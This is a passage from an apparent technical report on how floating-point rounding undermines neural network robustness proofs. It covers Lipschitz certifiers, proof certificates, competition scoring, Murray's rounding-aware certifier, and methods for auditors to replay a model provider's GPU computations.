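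For each pair of classes, the certifier uses a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast the gap between the network's two output scores can change as the input changes. If the input moves by at most ε, the gap changes by at most L × ε. An answer is therefore robust if the highest score leads every other score by more than L × ε, using the L for that pair. For example, if L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead must be greater than 1.5.

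To find L, the certifier multiplies the operator norms of the layers' matrices. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The certifier can ignore ReLU because ReLU never moves two points further apart. For the last layer, the certifier uses the difference between the two matrix rows that produce the scores.

The operator norm has to be approximated, and only an upper bound is safe. The usual approximation, power iteration, starts with a vector and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is the matrix M with its rows and columns exchanged. It approaches the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. After n steps, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then the 2ⁿ-th root of the result. This approaches the norm from above. For the matrix (2 0;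 0 1), whose operator norm is 2, the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Exact fractions get longer with every multiplication. Squaring a 16-digit number 12 times in succession produces a number with about 65,000 digits. The certifier therefore cuts the matrix entries to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a proven bound on what it cut off.

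Square roots also need upper bounds. The certifier starts with a guess r above the square root of x and repeatedly replaces it with (r + x/r)/2. For √2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, all above the true value of 1.414214.

#### Cost and results

Once the certifier has the Lipschitz bounds for a network, it needs about 8 milliseconds to check each answer. Computing the bounds on a laptop took 20 minutes for a network that classifies images of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and hours for one that classifies small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

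Exactness had little effect on the number of certified answers. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the answers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST). An earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues certified 95.76%, or two more images. Attacks found a nearby image with a different classification for about 2.5% of the test images, so at most 1.7% could be robust but uncertified.

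The method works well only for networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, and the certifier handles only simple ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). The CIFAR-10 network classified 57.7% of the test images correctly, about 30 percentage points below the best networks trained for this kind of robustness.

The work also uncovered three errors in the earlier certifier. It could calculate a much too small Lipschitz bound for networks with small weights, rounding could reduce the bound to zero, and it certified any answer for which all the scores were equal. Only the second error comes from rounding, so running the earlier program in higher precision would have left the other two in place.

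Users of the verified certifier still have to trust Dafny, its compiler and a few mathematical facts that the proof assumes, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The guarantee also doesn't cover rounding in the network's own execution.

Murray found exact fractions too slow for larger networks, so he runs Gram iteration in FP64 and tracks the largest possible rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster. He proved in Rocq that this method never underestimates the norm. But the Python implementation is not formally verified, so a bug could still make it unsound.

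### Certificates that a simpler program can check

Proof certificates let a verifier use fast floating-point arithmetic without users having to trust that arithmetic. The verifier records why no counterexample exists, and a much simpler program checks the record.

For linear constraints, the record can be a list of weights. Take the two inequalities

2x − 4y ≤ 1

−x + 2y ≤ −1

Doubling the second inequality and adding it to the first cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no x and y can satisfy both. The weights 1 and 2 are the certificate. Farkas' lemma states that such nonnegative weights exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. As with the linear programs in the proof of the Kepler conjecture, finding the weights takes a solver, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic.

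The weights don't have to be perfect. Suppose the inequalities are 3x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −0.5, and the solver returns the weights 0.333 and 1 instead of 1/3 and 1. The sum is

−0.001x ≤ −0.167

The x no longer cancels, but the inequality requires x to be at least 167. If x is an input that can't exceed 1, this is still a contradiction. A checker can treat the rounded weights as exact fractions and do this calculation without rounding. If the weights are too inaccurate, the check fails, but the checker never accepts a false proof.

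A ReLU neuron becomes linear once the verifier fixes whether it is on or off, so a certificate for a network is a tree. At each branching point, the verifier splits on the two states of one neuron, and each branch ends with a set of weights that rules out that case. The checker confirms that the tree covers every case and that each set of weights leads to a contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced proofs in this form, which the verifier Marabou can record. Verifiers often use the ReLU function to tighten bounds between splits, and the certificate must also justify each of these steps.

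Certificates can get large. The networks in ACAS Xu, a standard set of test problems, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each has 300 neurons. If a proof for one of them splits on 20 neurons in every branch, it has about a million cases. With one 8-byte weight per neuron in each case, the certificate would be 2.5 gigabytes. Exact arithmetic also makes the check slower than the floating-point calculation that produced the weights, although the checker doesn't have to search for anything.

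The checker can contain errors too, but it is short enough that its developers can write it in a proof assistant and prove that it never accepts an invalid certificate. Users then don't have to trust the solver, its tolerances or the code that chose the splits. They still have to check that the constraints in the certificate describe the right network and property, because a proof can be valid but apply to the wrong network.

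VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates yet. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### Checking a claimed counterexample

Checking a claimed counterexample means confirming that the input lies in the allowed region and running the network on it to confirm that the output violates the property. Rounding can affect both tests.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a fixed tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For the neuron h = max(0, 2x − 1) used earlier, with x between 0 and 1, the property that h never exceeds 1.0001 is true because h is at most 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.0001 would count as a counterexample because it gives h = 1.0002.

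The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running neural networks, and compare the output with the property:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Points | Refutes another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly within the region | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
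| Exactly within the region | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |

The tolerance on the output protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from ONNX Runtime's. For example, a tool may find an image for which a wrong label leads by 0.00001 by its own arithmetic, while the correct label leads by 0.00002 in the reference run. The tool still gets its points, but another tool that reported the network as robust loses no points.

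Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. Near the limit, the reference run's result depends on its own rounding, and a different program might give another answer. Fixing the software version makes the decision repeatable, but it doesn't show which tool's answer is correct for the network in exact arithmetic.

A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. On the ACAS Xu problems in 2026, a new tool called Agate correctly proved 85 properties but received 46 penalties, for a total of 85 × 10 − 46 × 150 = −6,050 points. Its developer reports that the counterexamples were invalid because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

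The competition's list of incorrect results has 955 cases for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The list includes missing counterexamples, so it can't be read as a list of false proofs, and it doesn't separate rounding errors from other causes.

### Problems with known answers

A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of them violates it. Its developer states that this isn't a proof. Yet SobolBox reported 204 properties as proved in the regular part of the 2026 competition and had only two incorrect results. Most of its answers may well be correct, but a low number of penalties is only weak evidence that a tool is sound.

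Benchmarks with known answers provide a better test. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with a total of 206 counterexamples that its developers know but that attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports a property as proved when it has a known counterexample must be wrong. The counterexamples have to be hard to find for the benchmark to test the proof method, because a verifier whose attack finds one doesn't need to attempt a proof.

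The networks use several designs and three activation functions, including ReLU, so the benchmark can reveal errors that affect only some designs or functions. Tsao and Talbot cite it for possible soundness problems in Marabou, although Marabou made no errors in their own nine tests. The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues say that some contain deliberately hidden counterexamples.

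Developers can't tell from a wrong answer on such a benchmark what caused it. They can rerun the problem in FP64, or with a smaller solver tolerance, to see whether rounding is a likely explanation, as with other suspicious results.

Developers can also test bounds without knowing the right answer, by running the network on random inputs from the region and checking that every neuron's value lies within the verifier's bounds for it. The verifier ACT includes such a check. In the three-digit example, running the neuron at z = 1 gives 1, which is above the supposed upper bound of 0.999. The test has to allow for rounding in the run itself to avoid false alarms. Random inputs can easily miss a small error, so passing the test doesn't prove that the bounds are valid.

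### When two verifiers agree

Agreement between two verifiers is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly reports a proof for 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong for one false property in 10,000. If all the errors come from a solver that both use with the same tolerance, both will be wrong for one in 100, and the second verifier adds nothing. In the one-neuron example, every verifier that compares h with the limit using a tolerance of 0.000001 will report the same false proof.

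Many competition tools share components or methods. According to their developers' descriptions, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and vibecheck use Gurobi for at least some problems. SuperSimple uses the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds. Bright has its own code but uses some of the same published methods as α,β-CROWN, so it could repeat a mistake in those methods but not a bug in α,β-CROWN's code.

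Checking a result with a second verifier is more useful if that verifier uses a different method and handles rounding differently. For example, a proof by PyRAT on the CPU, with outward-rounded bounds, adds more confidence in a result from a Gurobi-based verifier than another Gurobi-based proof would. The two verifiers should also use separate code to read the network and the property, since an error in shared code would affect both proofs.

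If only one verifier can solve the problem, its user can ask it to prove a slightly stronger property. In the one-neuron example, if the user lowers the limit by 0.00001, to 0.9999895, the largest output, 1, exceeds it by more than the tolerance, so the verifier no longer reports a proof. A property that holds by a wide margin, such as h never exceeding 1.1, would pass the same test. How much to change the limit depends on the network, because a small violation in an early layer can grow, as in the example where a tolerance of 0.00001 let a neuron's output reach 0.01. The test can expose a doubtful proof, but only valid bounds or a checked certificate can rule out an error.

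## Proving properties of the network as it actually runs

Outward rounding and checked certificates protect a proof from the verifier's own rounding errors. But most verifiers still treat the network as a formula over real numbers, so a property correctly proved for the formula may not hold for the program that actually runs.

### A function that should never decrease

SoftSign is an activation function defined as x / (1 + |x|). In real arithmetic it never decreases as x increases. For positive x, for example, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + x), which grows with x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two FP32 inputs between which it decreases. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The table shows the calculation for the five FP32 numbers from 15 upwards.

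| x | 1 + x, exact | 1 + x in FP32 | SoftSign in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 16.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |
| 15.00000381 | 16.00000381 | 16.00000381 | 0.9375 |

FP32 numbers are twice as far apart above 16 as just below it, so the computer has to round every other value of 1 + x. In the fourth row it rounds up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient slightly too small.

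An error in the last digit can invalidate a proof, though it is harmless in most programs. A verifier can bound a function that never decreases by evaluating it only at the two ends of the interval. For x between 15 and 15.00000381, this gives [0.9375, 0.93750006] with outward rounding. These bounds are correct for the exact function, but the FP32 result in the fourth row is below the lower bound.

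### Bounds for one order of addition can miss another

The order of additions can cause the same problem. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) illustrates this by adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in FP64, where neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart.

| Order | FP64 result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
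| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

All three intervals contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, as interval arithmetic guarantees. But if the verifier adds the two ones first and the deployed network adds from left to right, the verifier proves that the sum is exactly 2⁵³ + 2, while the network computes 2⁵³.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants, which verifiers use for provable guarantees, do not in general guarantee anything about the deployed network. They also built networks whose behavior depends on the deployment environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

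Interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations. Rounding to nearest never gives a smaller result than rounding down or a larger one than rounding up, so each computed value stays between its bounds. Fixed-order kernels are therefore useful for proofs as well as for benchmarks, provided the verifier's developers know the order. If the formats differ, the bounds can miss the computed value. For 16,777,216 + 1, FP64 bounds contain only 16,777,217, but FP32 returns 16,777,216.

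If the order of addition is unknown, the verifier can't try every possible order. There are 3 ways to add three numbers, about 34 million ways to add ten, and about 8 × 10²¹ ways to add twenty. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees are much harder to compute for deployed networks than for networks that use exact arithmetic.

Widening the result by the largest possible rounding error takes less computation, and it works because the error bound for a sum holds for any order of addition. In the example, this error is about 2 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵³ = 2, so the interval is roughly [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4], which contains the results of all three orders.

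Szász reports that his group has developed an algorithm that handles changes in the order of addition, and has built it into two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. He claims that only this approach can bound the numerical errors that the group's misleading networks exploit. In February 2026 the group was still preparing the work for publication, so other researchers had no paper to check the claim against.

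### Searching ordinary networks for false certificates

The false proofs that Jia and Rinard found came from a complete verifier, which leaves no safety margin because it finds the exact limit of robustness. A certifier based on Lipschitz bounds usually overestimates how fast a network's scores can change, and this overestimate might be large enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this with the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes with exact fractions, on their three image-classification networks.

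He first looked for any false certificate. Starting from a test image, his program moved towards the point where the network's answer changes. It then searched there for two inputs that the network classifies differently, although the certifier declares the first one robust at the distance between them. It found such pairs for all three networks, and he stopped after 30 for each. He confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic.

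| Format in which the network runs | Distance between the two inputs |
|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| FP32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The FP32 distances are tiny compared with the radii of 0.141 to 0.3 at which Tobler and colleagues certified these networks. They are also too small to separate two ordinary images. Pixels usually have 256 brightness levels, so changing one pixel by one level moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 2,000 times the largest FP32 distance in the table.

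The same argument fails for FP16, where the largest distance corresponds to more than two brightness levels in one pixel. But the search was not limited to images with 256 levels, so this doesn't show that ordinary images have false certificates in FP16.

Murray then looked for false certificates that a user might encounter. For every certified test image, he ran an attack to find another 256-level image within the standard radius that the FP32 network classifies differently. He found none for the three networks. The attack can miss counterexamples, but the result is plausible because rounding errors would have to exceed both the margin by which the image passed the test and the certifier's overestimate.

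He also showed that someone who controls a network's weights can cause false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii with little loss of accuracy. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic can't detect this because its calculation leaves out rounding errors.

### A certificate that includes rounding

Murray's own certifier still requires the highest score to exceed every other score by more than the Lipschitz bound L times the radius ε, and adds an allowance for rounding. A larger L can't account for rounding, because rounding can make two results differ by a fixed amount no matter how close their inputs are.

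For example, 1 + x in FP32 is exactly 1 when x is 2⁻²⁴, but 1.00000012 for the next larger FP32 value of x. The two inputs are 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, and the results are 17 million times as far apart.

The certifier therefore keeps the L of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. To show that the computed lead remains positive at some other input x′ within the radius, the proof makes three comparisons:

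1. The computed lead at x′ differs from the exact lead at x′ by at most E₂.
2. The exact lead at x′ is at most L × ε smaller than the exact lead at x.
3. The exact lead at x differs from the computed lead at x by at most E₁.

The user can observe only the computed lead at x. The answer is robust if

computed lead > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ covers only the input x, while E₂ must cover every input in the region. If L is 5 and ε is 0.3, a lead of 1.51 is enough in real arithmetic because it exceeds Lε = 1.5. With E₁ = 0.010 and E₂ = 0.012, the lead must exceed 1.5 + 0.010 + 0.012 = 1.522, so the certifier rejects the answer.

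#### How the allowance grows from layer to layer

The certifier calculates these allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, and its own additions and multiplications create new error. Leaving out some very small terms, and the rounding error of any constants that the layer adds, the rule is:

error after the layer ≤ N × (error before) + (n + 1) × u × N′ × (size of the input)

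N is the operator norm of the layer's matrix, n is the number of products in each sum, and u is the unit roundoff. N′ is the operator norm after replacing each matrix entry with its absolute value. The new error depends on N′ because the rounding errors may not cancel even when the positive and negative products do.

Suppose that n is 128, N is 2 and N′ is 5. The layer's input has a length of at most 10, and earlier rounding has moved it by up to 0.0001. In FP32, the error after the layer is at most

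2 × 0.0001 + 129 × 2⁻²⁴ × 5 × 10 ≈ 0.0006

Before using this rule, the certifier checks that no value in the layer can exceed the largest FP32 number for any input in the region. If all the checks pass, the theorem guarantees that every FP32 input within the radius gets the same classification.

The user can reduce the allowance before deployment by also running the network in FP64. The FP32 error at x is at most the difference between the two runs plus a tiny bound on the FP64 rounding error. The user can't measure the error at every other input in the region, but can bound it using the sizes of the values inside the network during the FP64 run, which are usually much smaller than in the worst case. A bound on how much these values can change within the radius makes the result valid for the whole region.

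### What the Rocq proof covers

Murray proved all the numbered theorems and lemmas of his paper in Rocq. The proofs rely on ten axioms, which state that the operator norm exists and has nine standard properties. He developed the proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it, but it can't check whether the axioms and definitions describe real networks. Murray audited the axioms, the definitions and the statements of the main theorems himself.

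The Rocq proofs don't cover the Python program. On the three networks from Tobler and colleagues, the program's real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the output of their verified certifier. This is good evidence that this part is correct, but Murray relied on careful auditing for the new code that handles rounding.

The Rocq proof also covers less than the written theory. According to standard numerical analysis, the error bound for sums holds for any order of addition. But the proof covers only sums computed one term at a time, while GPU kernels usually split their sums into parts.

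Subnormal numbers cause another gap. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces them with zero in FP32 and offers no supported way to turn this off. He explains how to enlarge the bounds to cover this case but has not proved the extension in Rocq. He avoided TensorFlow in his experiments and ran the networks on a processor, one operation at a time.

### The cost in certified inputs

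Allowing for rounding makes the test stricter, so fewer inputs pass. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier could certify. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Data | Radius | Real arithmetic | FP32 | FP32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
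| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

An input that loses its certificate may still be robust. The certifier just can't prove it with the larger allowance.

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27 percentage points, while the EMNIST-ByClass network, which has hidden layers of the same widths, loses only about one. The difference comes from the inputs rather than the network's size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its overall length is large, and the rounding allowance grows with this length. The requirement L × ε grows with the radius, which is small for CIFAR-10. On average, the rounding allowance is 1.09 times as large as L × ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times as large for EMNIST-ByClass.

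Wider networks also lose more certificates because their sums are longer. When Murray increased the width of a HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. Using measurements reduced the loss to at most 1.4 points.

The certifier loses no certificates in FP64 but can't certify any input in FP16. Someone who needs a proof for a small network may therefore find it easier to run the network in FP64 than to improve the verifier.

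### Comparison with ERAN

According to Murray, ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zürich that includes GPUPoly, is the only other public tool that accounts for floating-point execution and works on networks of this size. He compared his certifier with the modified version of GPUPoly, which calculates in FP64 and adds an allowance for FP32 rounding. This version underestimates rounding error, so its FP32 results are too favourable.

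The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. Murray's FP32 results include measurements.

| Data | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, FP32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
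| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more images than Murray's certifier in real arithmetic but far fewer in FP32. GPUPoly tracks each neuron separately and adds an allowance for rounding error to every product, and these allowances accumulate over the width and depth of the network. Murray's certifier adds a single allowance to the top class's lead over the others. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the modified GPUPoly on a data-centre GPU.

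The two tools certify slightly different properties. GPUPoly lets every pixel change by a small amount, and Murray chose that amount so that all the resulting images lie within the region his own certifier covers. GPUPoly therefore had a smaller region to cover, which should have made its task easier. But the training method for all of these networks keeps Lipschitz bounds small, which suits Murray's certifier.

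### Verifying the program instead of the formula

Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and apply a general software verifier. Such verifiers follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic for each operation. The C program also specifies the order of additions, which the usual file formats for neural networks leave open. A proof then applies to the program itself, as long as the compiler preserves its operations and the computer follows the floating-point standard.

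Manino and colleagues tested this approach with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs. Each program contains a property to check, and whether it holds for all inputs is supposed to be known in advance. For functions of a single FP32 number, the team tried all roughly four billion possible inputs. One program covers SoftSign's failure to increase. Others contain single layers or whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

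The team ran eight verifiers on every task, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. On average, 11% of the answers were correct, 3% were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
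| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Most wrong answers were false alarms, in which the verifier reported a counterexample to a true property. PeSCo's ten false proofs are more dangerous. They all occurred in networks that encode logical puzzles, the same kind of problem that led to false proofs in Tsao and Talbot's tests.

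Size was the main obstacle. On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the tasks with a single layer, which had at most ten inputs, but only 3% of the tasks with control networks from the neural network verification competition. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 tasks with networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, and ten of those involved the smallest networks, which had four neurons per layer.

Mathematical functions were another obstacle. For 180 tasks that call functions such as the exponential, the team supplied the source code of two mathematical libraries. One of them, MUSL, eliminated nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka and barely changed the number of correct ones. But CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had answered almost none of these tasks before, now gave mostly wrong answers. The benchmark's reference answers assume that every mathematical function rounds correctly, so Manino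 and colleagues warn that some could be wrong for libraries whose functions don't.

The benchmark seems to help developers. ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to zero after an earlier edition appeared. Between ESBMC's 2025 and 2026 versions, wrong answers fell from ten to zero, but the number of tasks solved also fell, from 231 to 114. Everyone on the team also works on ESBMC, though they made no changes to it for the study.

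### Networks that calculate only with integers

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. If every weight and every value between layers is a signed 8-bit integer, each product has a magnitude of at most 16,384. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products, so a layer with a few thousand inputs can't overflow, and a verifier doesn't have to model how the GPU splits the sum.

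This works only if every intermediate total stays within the range the hardware can represent. Suppose a chip caps each intermediate total at 127, the largest signed 8-bit number, and adds 100, 100 and −100. If it adds from left to right, it caps the first sum at 127 and gets a result of 27. If it adds the second and third numbers first, it gets 100.

The network also has to turn each large sum back into an 8-bit number for the next layer, which requires rounding. If the program divides by 128, a sum of 192 becomes 1.5, which one library may round to 2 and another may truncate to 1. Developers can specify the rounding rule exactly, and it applies once per sum instead of after every addition. The verifier still has to use the same rule, because a proof based on 1.5 applies to a different network.

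Small integers also make some properties easy to check. A SoftSign function that takes 8-bit integers has only 256 possible inputs, so a developer can store all the results in a table and confirm that they never decrease as the input increases. Testing every input isn't possible for whole networks, because even a 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, whose values can be combined in too many ways to test.

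Szász notes that networks often lose considerable accuracy when developers convert them to lower precision. The converted network is also a new function, so a proof about the original FP32 network doesn't apply to it. Many networks described as 8-bit still use floating-point numbers for scaling, normalisation or the softmax. These steps reintroduce the problems of floating-point arithmetic, so a developer who wants an integer-only proof has to replace them.

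For a small network in a safety-critical device, integer arithmetic is probably better if the network stays accurate enough. The developer controls both the program and the chip, so can write down every rounding rule. For a large network that already runs in floating point, converting and retesting it may take more work than adding a rounding allowance to the proof.

### How much this matters in practice

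One could conclude from Murray's search of ordinary networks that rounding matters little in practice, because the false certificates he found in FP32 involve changes far smaller than one brightness level. Manino and colleagues translated 208 competition tasks with known counterexamples into C, and in 206 of them at least one counterexample still worked. This also suggests that FP32 rounding rarely changes the answer for such networks, although checking counterexamples isn't the same as checking proofs.

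The opposing argument is that a guarantee has to hold for every network the verifier accepts, including unusual ones. People who trained a network themselves can see whether its training was normal, but they need a certificate less than someone who received the network from a supplier they don't fully trust. That recipient can't assume the rounding errors are as small as usual, and a proof in real arithmetic won't show whether they are large.

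Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different users. If a developer trained an FP32 network in the normal way and its answers have comfortable margins, a real-arithmetic proof is good evidence about the deployed program. If the weights come from outside, the user should require a proof that includes rounding. For small networks of the right type, there is little reason to omit rounding from the proof in either case, because Murray's check takes milliseconds and reduces the share of inputs certified by less than two percentage points on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and EMNIST-ByClass.

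Neither kind of proof is available for most large models in BF16. Murray's certifier rejects any network in which the number of terms in a sum times the unit roundoff reaches 1, because the error bounds become useless. BF16 sums reach this limit at 256 terms, and sums in language models have thousands. The actual errors are much smaller than the bounds suggest, because matrix units keep more digits than BF16 while adding. Murray proposes extending the theory to such units as future work.

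## Repeating another party's computation on different hardware

When no verifier can handle a model, an outsider can still check individual outputs by running the model again. A customer may want to know whether a provider uses the model it advertises, and an auditor may want to confirm how a company obtained a test result. Providers have a reason to cheat because a smaller model or one with compressed parameters costs less to run. But rerunning the model on another type of GPU will usually give a slightly different output, even if the original was computed as claimed.

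A cryptographic proof would make the rerun unnecessary, but it takes far too long for language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take about a month.

### Replaying every bit

Exact replay is the easiest test to judge, because any difference means something other than rounding has changed. It works if the auditor has the same GPU model and can copy all the settings Cankaya lists. If the GPUs differ, both parties can use kernels that fix the order of addition, such as those of Cooper and colleagues. But the provider then has to use these slower kernels for every request that someone might audit.

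In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed a method for checking training runs on different hardware. According to *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), the method rounds intermediate results so that small differences can't build up, and the company that trains the model stores its rounding decisions. The auditor needs these decisions when a value lies almost halfway between two adjacent numbers in the format. In BF16, for example, the halfway point between 1 and the next number is 1.00390625. If one machine's result is slightly above this and the other's is slightly below, they round to different numbers unless the auditor follows the stored decision. The drawback is the amount of storage these decisions take.

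Hawkeye leaves the provider's kernels unchanged. It simulates NVIDIA's matrix units on an ordinary processor, so the auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Badash and colleagues first had to find out which products a matrix unit adds together. They gave one group of products large values that cancel, 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, and set all the others to 2⁻²⁰. Then they repeated the calculation with zeros in place of the large values. If the unit adds that group first, the large values cancel before the small ones are added, and the two results are identical. Otherwise, some of the small values are lost when added to the large ones, so the results differ.

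The group sizes found for the A100 and H100 chip generations match the models by Khattak and Mikaitis. The unit adds the running total together with each group.

### Recovering the order of a longer sum

A kernel combines many such groups, and its order of addition is often unknown. Tools such as FPRev can recover it from the outputs alone. FPRev puts a large number M at one position of the sum, −M at another and 1 everywhere else. In FP32, M can be 2³⁰, because adding 1 or 2 to it has no effect. Any 1 that joins the sum before M and −M cancel is lost, so the result is the number of ones added afterwards.

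With four numbers, this test distinguishes adding from left to right from adding in pairs:

| Positions of M and −M | Result, left to right | Result, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting the result from four gives the size of the smallest partial sum that contains both positions. For positions 1 and 3, that partial sum contains three numbers if the hardware adds from left to right, and all four if it adds in pairs. Repeating the test for other pairs of positions reveals the whole order, provided that the order doesn't depend on the values. It would if matrix units sorted their inputs, but Badash and colleagues found no sign that they do. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) also deals with reconstructing kernel behaviour from outside.

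### The cost and limits of emulation

Hawkeye reproduced the GPU's results bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, it took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, depending on the number format and the GPU being emulated. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion additions and multiplications per token, which at that speed would take about six seconds, or more than an hour and a half for 1,000 tokens. Badash and colleagues consider a slow check acceptable because an auditor has to repeat a computation only once.

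Badash and colleagues haven't yet replayed a whole model. Operations such as attention need more reverse engineering, and Hawkeye covers only some NVIDIA chips so far. The team tested it against its own kernels, which call the matrix units directly. Badash and colleagues state that an auditor only needs to know which GPU the provider used, but a provider's kernels may split long sums differently on the same GPU. The auditor therefore also needs the kernel's order of addition, either from the provider or from a test like the one above.

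### Accepting results within a tolerance

An auditor can also accept small differences and reject large ones. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. A single tolerance for the final output would have to allow for the worst-case errors of all the layers and would be too wide to be useful.

TAO calculates one kind of tolerance from rounding-error theory. The worst-case bound for a sum grows with the number of terms, n. Yao and colleagues also use a statistical bound, which is about 4√n times the unit roundoff times the sum of the magnitudes. For 4,096 terms in FP32, this reduces the tolerance from 0.024% to 0.0015% of that sum. The statistical bound holds with a probability of at least 99.93% for each sum if the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, so it is not a strict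 guarantee, especially for a matrix with millions of entries.

The other kind of tolerance comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and compared the results of every operation. For each operation, they recorded the largest difference, the median difference and 20 other percentiles. They set the tolerance for each of these at three times its highest value across all inputs and pairs of GPUs. A provider that changed every number by the largest amount that rounding ever causes would pass a test of the largest difference but fail a test of the median.

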